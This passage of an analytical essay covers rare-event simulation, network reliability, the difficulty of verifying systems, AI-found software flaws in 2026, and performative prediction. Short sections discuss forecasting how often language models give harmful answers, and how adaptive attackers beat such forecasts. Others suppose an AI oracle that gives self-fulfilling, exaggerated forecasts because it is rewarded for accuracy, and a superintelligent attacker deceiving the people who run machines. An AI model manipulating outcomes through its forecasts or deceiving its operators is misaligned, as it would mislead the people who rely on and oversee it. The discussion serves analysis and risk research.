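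Splitting copies the simulation runs that come closest to disaster and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose the pressure in a tank has to pass six levels before the tank bursts, and a run at one level has one chance in ten of reaching the next. An engineer starts 5,400 runs, and about 540 reach the first level. She makes ten copies of each, disturbs the copies slightly so that they develop differently, and continues them. She repeats this at each level before the last, and about 540 runs end with a burst tank. Multiplying the fractions that succeeded at the six stages gives her an estimate of about one in a million. If all runs at a given level are equally likely to reach the next, her error is about 10%, after only 32,400 partial runs.

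*Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models* (Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet, 2017) used a related method to study 90-day heat waves in western Europe. The algorithm paused its simulations every eight days, discarded some of those in which Europe had been cool and copied some of those in which it had been warm. Weights like those in importance sampling then corrected for the selection. With about 1,000 simulated years in total, the method could estimate the frequency of heat waves that occur once in one to ten million years, more than a thousand times as efficiently as ordinary simulation. An ordinary run of 1,000 years contained only one heat wave more than 2°C above normal, while one of the experiments using the algorithm produced several hundred with less computation.

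These frequencies come from a fairly simple climate model with permanent mid-July conditions, and the real climate may differ. The method also worked because a 90-day heat wave builds up gradually, so a run that has already been warm for a month is a good one to copy. Ragone and colleagues expect that finding a suitable score for each kind of event will be hard. In the 40-valve plant with a single leaking setting, a near miss looks normal, so the engineer cannot tell which runs to copy.

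A more intelligent forecaster could find better scores, for example by using a fast AI model to forecast which simulations are heading towards an extreme. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines an AI emulator with rare-event sampling in the climate model that Ragone and colleagues used.

### When a fast estimate comes with a guarantee

For some problems, theorists have found fast methods that stay accurate however rare the disaster is. They study these problems using the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1979. Solving a problem in NP means deciding whether a solution exists, and solving the corresponding problem in #P means counting the solutions, such as the valve settings that cause a leak. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in #P.

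One of Valiant's main motives was to explain why network reliability is hard to calculate. In this problem, each link, such as a power line or data cable, fails independently with a known probability. Calculating the exact chance that the whole network stays connected is #P-hard, and so is calculating the exact chance that one given point can still reach another.

Approximate answers can be much easier to compute. Karger, in *A Randomized Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme*, gave an algorithm for estimating the chance that link failures disconnect a network. With high probability its estimate is within any chosen relative error ε, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the network and in 1/ε. If the chance of disconnection is fairly large, ordinary simulation is enough. If it is tiny, any disconnection will almost certainly involve the failure of every link in one of the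 smallest, or nearly smallest, sets whose loss would disconnect the network. A network with n junctions has at most n(n − 1)/2 of the smallest sets and not too many that are nearly as small, so a computer can list them and estimate the chance that every link in at least one of them fails.

Feng, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Approximating two-terminal network reliability*, found an efficient algorithm for estimating the chance that a signal gets from one given point in a network to another. It works a little like splitting, since it saves the state of its search at each junction it reaches and starts new searches from there. But they also showed that an equally good algorithm for estimating the chance that the signal *fails* to get through is unlikely to exist, because it would give an efficient way to approximate another counting problem, #BIS, which theorists conjecture is impossible.

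Only one of the two chances is easy to approximate, even though they add up to 1. This is possible because the guarantee concerns relative error, and an error that is small relative to a large number can be enormous relative to a small one. If the signal fails once in a billion attempts, an estimate of 0.99 for its chance of success is only about 1% too low, but it implies a chance of failure ten million times too high.

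Failure between two given points is also harder to estimate because there can be vastly more ways to choose the smallest set of breaks that causes it. Suppose 20 separate cables connect the control room to the emergency shut-off, and each has ten segments. The signal fails if every cable has a break, and there are 10²⁰ ways to break one segment of each. In this simple layout the engineer can calculate each cable's chance of failure and multiply them, but nobody knows an efficient method that works for every network.

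The valve problem is even harder. As with the plant's alarm, any estimate with a small relative error would reveal whether any setting leaks, and deciding that is NP-complete. However, *Principled Network Reliability Approximation* (2018) gives a method that efficiently produces estimates with accuracy guarantees for general networks, provided it can use a black box that solves NP problems. In practice, SAT solvers can often serve as that black box. A superintelligence with better solvers could therefore often estimate the chance of failure as well as find failures, though its solvers might still be too slow on some networks.

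### What a clean record shows

These methods all need the probability of each part's failure as an input. Sometimes the only evidence for that probability is a record with no failures.

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is approximately

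p = 3/n

A plant that has run for 30 years without a leak could therefore still have a nearly 10% chance of leaking next year. To establish from the record alone that the chance is below one in a million per year, the engineer would need three million years without a leak, or a year's leak-free records from three million identical plants. Some risks have only one short record. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If every year carried the same risk, this record would be compatible with an annual chance of up to 3.7%.

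A computer can simulate three million years of a plant's operation without a leak, but the 3/n rule then bounds only the chance of a leak in the simulated plant, which may lack a pipe that the real one has. Near misses and knowledge of the mechanism can justify an estimate much lower than 3/n, but that estimate depends on an argument that may be wrong.

### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is the chance only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

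P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose the argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has one chance in 1,000 of happening. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so making its calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

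The estimate that one argument in 1,000 is flawed may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They acknowledge that the chance of a catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, and their conclusion depends on it. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the second term would be one in a billion, no larger than the report's figure.

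Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the stars. The analysis involved about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

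The experts' argument had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected after the collider had been running for five years. People can observe only a universe in which their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The 3/n rule has the same problem for any disaster that would leave no observers. Tegmark and Bostrom used a method that allowed for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, which was even lower than the experts' estimate.

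*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk about such risks. Nobody could take such a figure at face value unless the chance of a serious mistake in the argument were about as small.

Independent arguments can reduce the risk that a safety estimate rests on a mistake. If two arguments each have one chance in 1,000 of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Arguments that share an assumption give less protection, because one mistake can invalidate both. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used two arguments to address the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might create dangerous black holes. They argued that such black holes would evaporate almost at once, and that if they were instead stable and able to consume the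 Earth quickly, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, model and theory, and a superintelligence could reduce some of these much more easily than others. It could check every calculation, perhaps with formal proofs, but that wouldn't have helped the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. A better physicist might have noticed the omission. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old would have been harder to correct by thought alone, because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which helps heat the planet.

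### Storms stronger than any in the data

AI weather models run much faster than physics-based ones, so they could simulate an enormous number of years in which to count disasters. This works only if the models can produce realistic disasters worse than any in their training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several versions of an AI model, FourCastNet, on weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed all data containing tropical cyclones of roughly Category 3 or above. Each version then forecast 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 of about Category 5, the strongest class.

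The version trained on all the data forecast these storms fairly well. The version trained without strong cyclones hardly ever predicted a storm much more intense than those in its training data. When it started from a storm that was already stronger, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Yet it forecast ordinary weather and weak cyclones as well as the other versions did, so the usual tests would not have revealed the fault. A version trained without a random quarter of the data performed normally, which shows that having less data was not the cause.

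When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean, the model predicted strong cyclones there much better than a model trained on no strong cyclones. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) later found a similar pattern for Dubai's record rainfall in April 2024. Rainfall averaged over the area around the city reached about 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training data for that area. Two AI models still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The researchers attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data, and report no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker storms.

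AI models can be very good at forecasting cyclones when their training data include strong ones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that WeatherNext Cyclones, which has made live forecasts since June 2025, predicts storm tracks more than a day further ahead than the best global models and predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three models on 178 cyclones and found that the two in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe.

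There is also some evidence that models can sometimes extrapolate beyond their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms over southeast Texas. When the most severe storms were left out of its training data, it still produced storms of comparable length and intensity. But estimating risk also requires getting the frequency of such storms right, and the longest records are too short to check this for the rarest ones.

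### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers can check rare-event estimates much more easily for a language model, because they can run it billions of times. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating the chance that a small model, given random text, would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The true chances were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would produce the token less than once on average. To check the estimates, Wu and Hilton obtained the true chances from 4.3 billion runs.

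To estimate the probability of a rare output token, Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling, which searches for texts that make the token more likely, with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary texts. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling depends on finding texts that produce the rare output, which is sometimes impossible in practice. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate that a random input has about one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of doing so. This estimate assumes that the function behaves like a random one, which nobody has proved.

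*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive rare-event sampling to the same problem. Text is hard to change in small steps, so the method works on the numbers inside the model instead. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) covers models that a tester can query only from outside.

Developers also want to know whether a harmful answer that never appeared in a small test will appear once millions of people use the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce such an answer, even when the chance is tiny. It then fits a line to the ten most dangerous queries, relating a query's danger, on a suitable logarithmic scale, to its rarity. Extending the line forecasts how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger set.

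When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts for the single worst query came that close, and 34% were too low. They assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who learns which queries work and writes more like them will get harmful answers more often than forecast.

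## Why is ruling out every threat harder than finding one?

Someone who wants a harmful answer from a language model needs only one query that works, while the developer has to block every query that would work. Attackers and defenders often face this imbalance, which complexity theory makes precise by placing their tasks in different classes.

### Four questions about one network

Suppose a network has five machines, A to E, and six links: A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D, C–E and D–E. An intruder can take it over from any three machines that all have links to one another. Both A, B, C and C, D, E are groups of this kind. The defender can disconnect machines. If x stands for an attack and y for a defence, there are four questions to ask:

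| Question | Logical form | Class | Answer here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an attack succeed? | There is an x that works | NP | Yes, from A, B and C |
| Is the network safe? | Every x fails | coNP | No |
| Can disconnecting one machine make it safe? | There is a y such that every x fails | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Yes, disconnect C |
| Who wins if the two sides take turns? | There is a move such that for every reply there is a move, and so on | PSPACE | Whoever moves first |

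For the last question, suppose each side gets one move before the attack. The defender can disconnect a machine, and the intruder can entrench himself in one so that she can't disconnect it. If she moves first, she disconnects C and no group of three remains. If he moves first, he entrenches himself in C, and one group remains no matter which machine she then disconnects.

Five machines are easy to check by hand, but the work grows quickly as both the network and the group the intruder needs get larger. With 100 machines and groups of 20, checking one proposed group means looking at 190 links, but there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups. A computer that checked a billion groups per second would need about 17,000 years to check them all. A designer who may disconnect ten machines has 17 trillion ways to choose them, and for each choice she must rule out every attack that remains.

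The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes that starts with NP and coNP and adds a level for each further switch between "there is" and "for every". Grüne, Johannes and colleagues (2026), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems*, proved that this pattern is general. When an opponent can first block parts of the solution, 26 classic NP-complete problems, including the search for a fully linked group, become complete for the second level. More rounds of blocking and protecting raise the problems one level at a time, and they become PSPACE-complete if the number of rounds can grow with the problem's size.

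If the defender can respond, the attacker needs a plan that works against every response, so he faces the PSPACE problem too. The saying that an attacker needs only one success assumes that she does not respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that attackers commonly need several steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to detect them. If an attack takes ten steps and she has an independent 20% chance of detecting each, he goes undetected only about 11% of the time.

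### Proving that no threat exists

NP is defined by proofs that can be checked quickly, which theorists call certificates. For example, the names of 20 machines that are all linked to one another are a certificate that the large network is vulnerable.

Some safe networks have certificates as well. Suppose the defender can colour the 100 machines with 19 colours so that linked machines always have different colours. Twenty fully linked machines would need 20 colours, so the network contains no such group, and the sceptic can confirm the colouring by checking at most 4,950 links. But not every safe network has such a colouring. For example, a ring of five machines contains no fully linked group of three, but it still needs three colours because five is odd. As with the plant's valves, nobody knows a type of short certificate that covers every safe case, and most theorists believe that none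 exists.

The designer has the same difficulty. She can say which ten machines to disconnect, but she may have no short proof that disconnecting them is enough.

In practice, she can use a search for attacks to design the defence. Suppose she first proposes disconnecting A in the small network. A solver finds the attack from C, D and E. If she proposes D instead, it finds the attack from A, B and C. Only C belongs to both groups, so she tries C, and the solver finds no remaining attack. Each attack it finds rules out many proposals at once, so she may finish long before trying them all, though the search still takes exponential time in the worst case.

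### Rice's theorem and finite machines

For unrestricted programs, ruling out threats is impossible in general. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't.

The proof uses the halting problem. To learn whether a harmless program halts, someone could write a second program that runs the first and then wipes the disk. The second program is dangerous if and only if the first one halts, so a perfect detector of dangerous programs would also perfectly predict halting, which no program can do. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

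In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint from June, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that the finite memory of real computers doesn't solve the verification problem, even though an inspector could in principle examine every state of one. For a fixed finite system, checking properties written in a sufficiently expressive logical language is PSPACE-hard. For all finite systems together, the problem is undecidable, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier of a general AI can be always right, able to settle every case, and fast at once.

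The PSPACE result concerns the hardest properties the language can express. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that other properties may be tractable, so the result doesn't establish that any particular AI system is hard to verify, or that the safety properties people care about are among the hard ones. Gumbau Mezquita also overstates the result when he infers from P ≠ PSPACE that some properties have no sub-exponential method, because that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods.

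The undecidability result applies to a verifier that must cover every possible finite system, whereas an engineer needs to certify only the one she plans to run. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI that rewrites itself could become a different system. But its designer could allow only changes that come with a checked proof of safety. This rule would block some harmless improvements, but neither Rice's theorem nor Trakhtenbrot's excludes it, because it doesn't have to decide every case.

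### Systems that are easy to verify

A checker that answers "safe" or "not proved" can be fast and reliable. The compiler for the programming language Rust works this way. It rejects programs when it can't verify that they use memory safely, including some that would have been harmless. This blocks very common classes of flaw, though not all of them, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla uses Rust in its Firefox browser, but it can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of older code.

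A network designer can make the same trade. If she assigns every machine to one of 19 departments and forbids links within a department, the departments serve as the colours. No group of 20 machines can then ever be fully linked, whatever other links people add.

Engineers have also proved real software correct. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 200,000 lines to cover about 8,700 lines of code, and about 20 person-years of work, including the supporting tools. A computer can check such a proof far faster than people can write it, and a proof that passes certifies that a whole class of flaws is absent. AI systems that write formal proofs could greatly reduce the effort required. However, the guarantee holds only if the proof's assumptions are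 true, such as seL4's assumption that the hardware behaves as described.

A defender can also block many attacks at a point they share, as machine C shows. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) describes a controller for supermarket refrigerators with 14 published flaws, two of which attackers were already exploiting. The manufacturer no longer issues fixes. Clubic advises shops to replace the device and, until then, to keep it off the open internet, which blocks direct attacks from outside, whichever flaw they use.

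### Software flaws found and fixed in 2026

AI has recently made it much easier to find flaws in software. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that more than 100,000 flaws had been published in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. In April, Mozilla released a version of Firefox with fixes for 271 flaws that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found.

Repairs have been slower in many other projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for finding flaws in important software, reported in May that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for open-source software, as of 2 November:

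| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, though many reports may have been too recent for a fix. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, and the reason for the difference isn't clear. It compares that count with all 37,966 candidates, which makes progress look worse than it is because outside firms have reviewed only about a sixth of them.

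The confirmed figure should also be read with caution. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers may decide not to fix. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor.

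Large companies have coped better. In July, Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update, compared with 11 in a similar update a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Google's own staff had reported 401 of the 433. But Hendrix and Faler mention outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations that hurried patches may have caused.

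VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws and says this share has stayed stable, according to Clubic. With twice as many flaws published, a stable share would mean roughly twice as many exploited, yet Business Standard found no rise in the US government's catalogue by July. Attackers have become faster, with VulnCheck's median time from publication to first exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

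So far, the gains have gone mainly to defenders who can repair their own software quickly. The security expert Schneier (2026) writes in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that the technology favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users fast. Volunteers who maintain free software often can't, and the owners of abandoned devices have no patches to install. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more overall, and notes that the answer depends partly on who gets access to the models.

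### Closed and open classes

Mozilla concludes from its experience that the "defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. This treats the flaws in Firefox as a closed class, meaning that a thorough search could find every member. Large near-Earth asteroids are such a class, since surveys can keep reducing the number left to find. An open class has members that nobody can list in advance, such as undiscovered viruses or the flaws in software that people haven't written yet.

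A finite class can still be too large to search, like the settings of the 100-valve plant. It is also hard to know when a search is complete. An earlier Claude model had found 22 security flaws in Firefox before Mythos Preview found 271. In November, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of these may be in code added since April, so they don't refute Mozilla's claim, but they are a reason not to assume that no flaws remain when one model finds no more. As with the 3/n rule, a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out threats it would rarely or never detect.

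Testers can measure how many flaws a search misses if they plant the flaws themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. If a program had ten flaws and the system had a 61% chance of fixing each, independently, it would fix all ten less than 1% of the time. To fix all ten 99% of the time, it would need a 99.9% chance of fixing each flaw.

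New code keeps adding possible flaws to rule out. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) warns that AI assistants now generate throwaway applications whose flaws no public database records. Mozilla's argument depends on Firefox having a modular design that people can understand, and Mozilla acknowledges that AI-written code could make software too complicated for people to understand.

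### Equally capable adversaries

A superintelligent defender could probably find nearly every flaw that a human attacker could. If the attacker is equally capable, the outcome depends on how many flaws both sides can find and how quickly the defender can fix them.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. If the defender fixes everything it finds before the attack, the attacker can use about 1,000 × p × (1 − p) flaws. That is about 10 flaws when p is 1%, 250 at 50%, and 10 again at 99%. At 99.99% it is 0.1, so the attacker will probably have nothing to use. If more intelligence raises p equally for both sides, it therefore helps the attacker until p reaches 50% and the defender after that.

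Slow repairs reverse that later advantage. If each side finds 99% of the flaws but the defender fixes only one in eight of those it finds, the attacker can use about 870, and better searching on both sides raises that number. Even prompt repairs don't eliminate every flaw if developers keep adding new ones.

Few experiments pit evenly matched systems against each other. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports 23 matches in which AI teams each defended their own machine and attacked their opponent's. The teams patched a flaw in 54.3% of deployments and gained initial access to the opponent's machine in 28.3%. These rates measure different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show that defence has the advantage. A defender who had to prevent every intrusion would have failed in more than a quarter of cases.

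If a superintelligent defender ran only software with proofs like seL4's, an equally capable attacker would look for a weakness outside the specification, such as unexpected hardware behaviour. It could also deceive the people who run the machines.

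## Can people be predicted when they respond to the prediction?

People can read forecasts of their behavior, and some try to outwit the forecaster. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the difficulty with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent. The train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. His enemy Moriarty follows in a faster train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out and stop at Canterbury too, and then Holmes should stay on to Dover. Each further step of reasoning reverses the choice, so neither man can work out where to get off by being cleverer. Morgenstern thought a similar regress made correct public forecasts of an economy impossible.

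### Forecasts that come true

Many public forecasts can avoid the regress and still be correct after people respond to them. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's paper on election polls from the same year showed that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and responds continuously to the forecast.

Suppose 800 cars cross a town's bridge on a normal Friday evening. The council publishes a forecast P, and drivers who expect a crowd stay at home, so 900 − P/2 cars come. If the council publishes 800, only 500 cars come. If it publishes 600, exactly 600 come. A forecast that comes true once published is called a fixed point. The bridge can carry at most 1,000 cars, so a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1,000 can't be too low. If the number of cars changes without jumps as the forecast changes,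 some forecast from 0 to 1,000 must be exactly right. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result when a forecaster publishes many figures at once.

To find this forecast, the council has to know how drivers will respond, including how many will believe it. If half the drivers ignore the forecast, 850 − P/4 cars come, and the correct forecast is 680. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters may never learn enough to find the correct forecast, even though it exists.

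Other critics doubted the theorem's assumptions. One objection was that votes come in whole numbers, so the response to a poll can't be strictly continuous. This matters little in a large electorate, where one vote changes the result by a tiny fraction of a percent. Jordan (1980) raised a more serious problem in *On the predictability of economic events*. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

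A sudden jump in how people respond to a forecast can also mean that no forecast is correct. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that fits the chemical plant. The engineer posts the probability that a worn valve will fail this week. If she posts 50% or more, a mechanic replaces the valve and it doesn't fail. Otherwise, nobody touches it and it fails. Any probability she posts is therefore wrong, though 50% is the least wrong.

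The jump disappears if the mechanic replaces the valve at random, with a probability equal to the posted forecast P. The chance of failure is then 1 − P, so a forecast of 50% is correct. A crowd can have the same effect even if no one acts at random. If a thousand mechanics each have a different threshold for replacing a valve, the share of valves that fail changes almost smoothly with the forecast. A forecaster may therefore be able to publish a correct figure for a population even when no correct figure exists for an individual member.

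### Forecasters who learn from their mistakes

Grunberg and Modigliani complained in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that the philosopher Roger Buck had misread their theorem. He took it to mean that a forecaster whose forecasts keep failing will eventually predict the public's response correctly. The theorem shows only that a correct forecast exists, not that revising failed forecasts will lead to it.

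Companies that use machine learning routinely face this question. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Companies usually respond to such shifts in the data by retraining the model on recent data, but using the new model shifts the data again. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining on those data would give the same model.

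Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

- ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit.
- β measures how quickly the slope of the error changes as the data or the model change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the error, which measures how sharply it favours one best model.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the process converges if ε < γ/β. In the bridge example, ε is 1/2, and β and γ are equal if the council uses squared error. If the council first forecasts 500 and then uses each count as its next forecast, it will publish 650, 575 and 612.5, and the forecast's distance from 600 will halve each time.

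If drivers respond four times as strongly, 1,800 − 2P cars come, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1,000. The correct forecast is still 600, but ε is 2. The council publishes 500, 800 and 200, and then alternates between 1,000 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining can also fail to converge if the error isn't smooth or lacks enough curvature, however weakly the data depend on the prediction.

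Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge on a wider range of problems. If the council published the average of all its counts so far, it would forecast 500, 800, 500 and then 600, and would stay at 600. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the theory to neural networks by treating the data as a response to a model's predictions rather than to its internal parameters. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes methods that limit how much the model can change in one round.

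A stable model can still perform badly. Suppose a cinema shows θ foreign films, which creates public interest of 0.75θ, and its profit is that interest times θ, minus θ²/2. If it starts with θ = 1 and each season chooses the θ that would maximise profit at the interest it last observed, it will schedule 0.75, then 0.56, and so on towards zero. Its forecasts become more accurate while its profit falls from 0.25 to zero. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can converge to the worst possible model, as it does here, and proposes methods that directly minimise the loss after people respond.

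### Choosing which forecast comes true

When several forecasts would each come true, the forecaster can choose between them. If depositors withdraw only when they expect others to, a forecast of a bank run and a forecast of no run can both be correct. Palacio-Vera calls such people trackers because they do what they expect others to do. If everyone in a group is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when nobody could have made a correct private one. The forecaster's main problem is then being believed. Drivers who avoid crowds are what he calls hermits. When there are enough hermits, the outcome tends to settle at one level that the forecaster can't choose.

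A superintelligence that people trusted could use this power to prevent a panic. It could also misuse the power, and an ordinary reward for accuracy might encourage that. Suppose a borrower's chance of default is 70% plus one-fifth of the amount by which the bank's forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is exactly right, with an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% raises the chance of default only to 76.7%, so it is wrong, but its average squared error is lower, at about 0.1833, because the exaggeration makes the outcome less uncertain. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study this problem for an AI oracle, a system that only answers questions. They argue that training that ignores the effect of the oracle's forecasts on the world leads to forecasts that come true. But when several forecasts would come true, such training wouldn't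 determine which one the oracle gives.

### Opponents who randomise

An opponent wants the forecast to fail. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that the theory of performative prediction assumes a smooth response instead of modelling what people want. A burglar who always goes to the less guarded door doesn't respond smoothly, since moving one guard may make him switch doors.

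Matching pennies is the simplest game of this kind. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who decides by tossing a fair coin will win half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. Even an opponent who knows this strategy and has unlimited computing power can't do better than that, unless they can observe or predict the toss.

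Von Neumann and Morgenstern solved the Holmes problem in this way in 1944. They valued Holmes's capture at 100 for Moriarty, his escape to the Continent at −50 and his escape at Canterbury at 0. Holmes should get out at Canterbury with probability 60%. Moriarty then gets an average of 40 whether he goes to Dover or Canterbury, so further thought about Holmes doesn't help him. Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 60%. If both men follow these strategies, Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time.

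People are bad at making up random sequences. For example, they tend to switch between heads and tails too often. In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a simple machine that looked for such habits, and it won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds against people. A superintelligence could presumably find subtler patterns. But anyone who suspects they are being predicted can flip a real coin instead, so the advantage would last longest against people who don't know about the prediction.

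### Opponents who learn about each other

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young asked whether rational players who start out ignorant of each other's preferences can learn to predict each other by playing repeatedly. They replaced the money in matching pennies with prizes such as ice cream and milk shakes, so that neither player knows how much the other values each outcome. The proof idea is easiest to see when the players think only about the next round:

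1. A strictly rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her, given her forecast of her opponent.
2. Suppose the past rounds lead her to forecast heads with probability 12.7%. Her tastes would have to balance at exactly that figure. If they came from a continuous range of possible tastes, the chance of this is zero.
3. Both players therefore choose one side of the coin with certainty, and a good predictor would know which.
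4. If both knew, one of them would want to switch. At least one player's forecast must therefore be wrong.

The theorem extends this to players who plan ahead, whatever method they use to learn. In some games, a positive fraction of the time, at least one player's forecast differs substantially from what the opponent is about to do.

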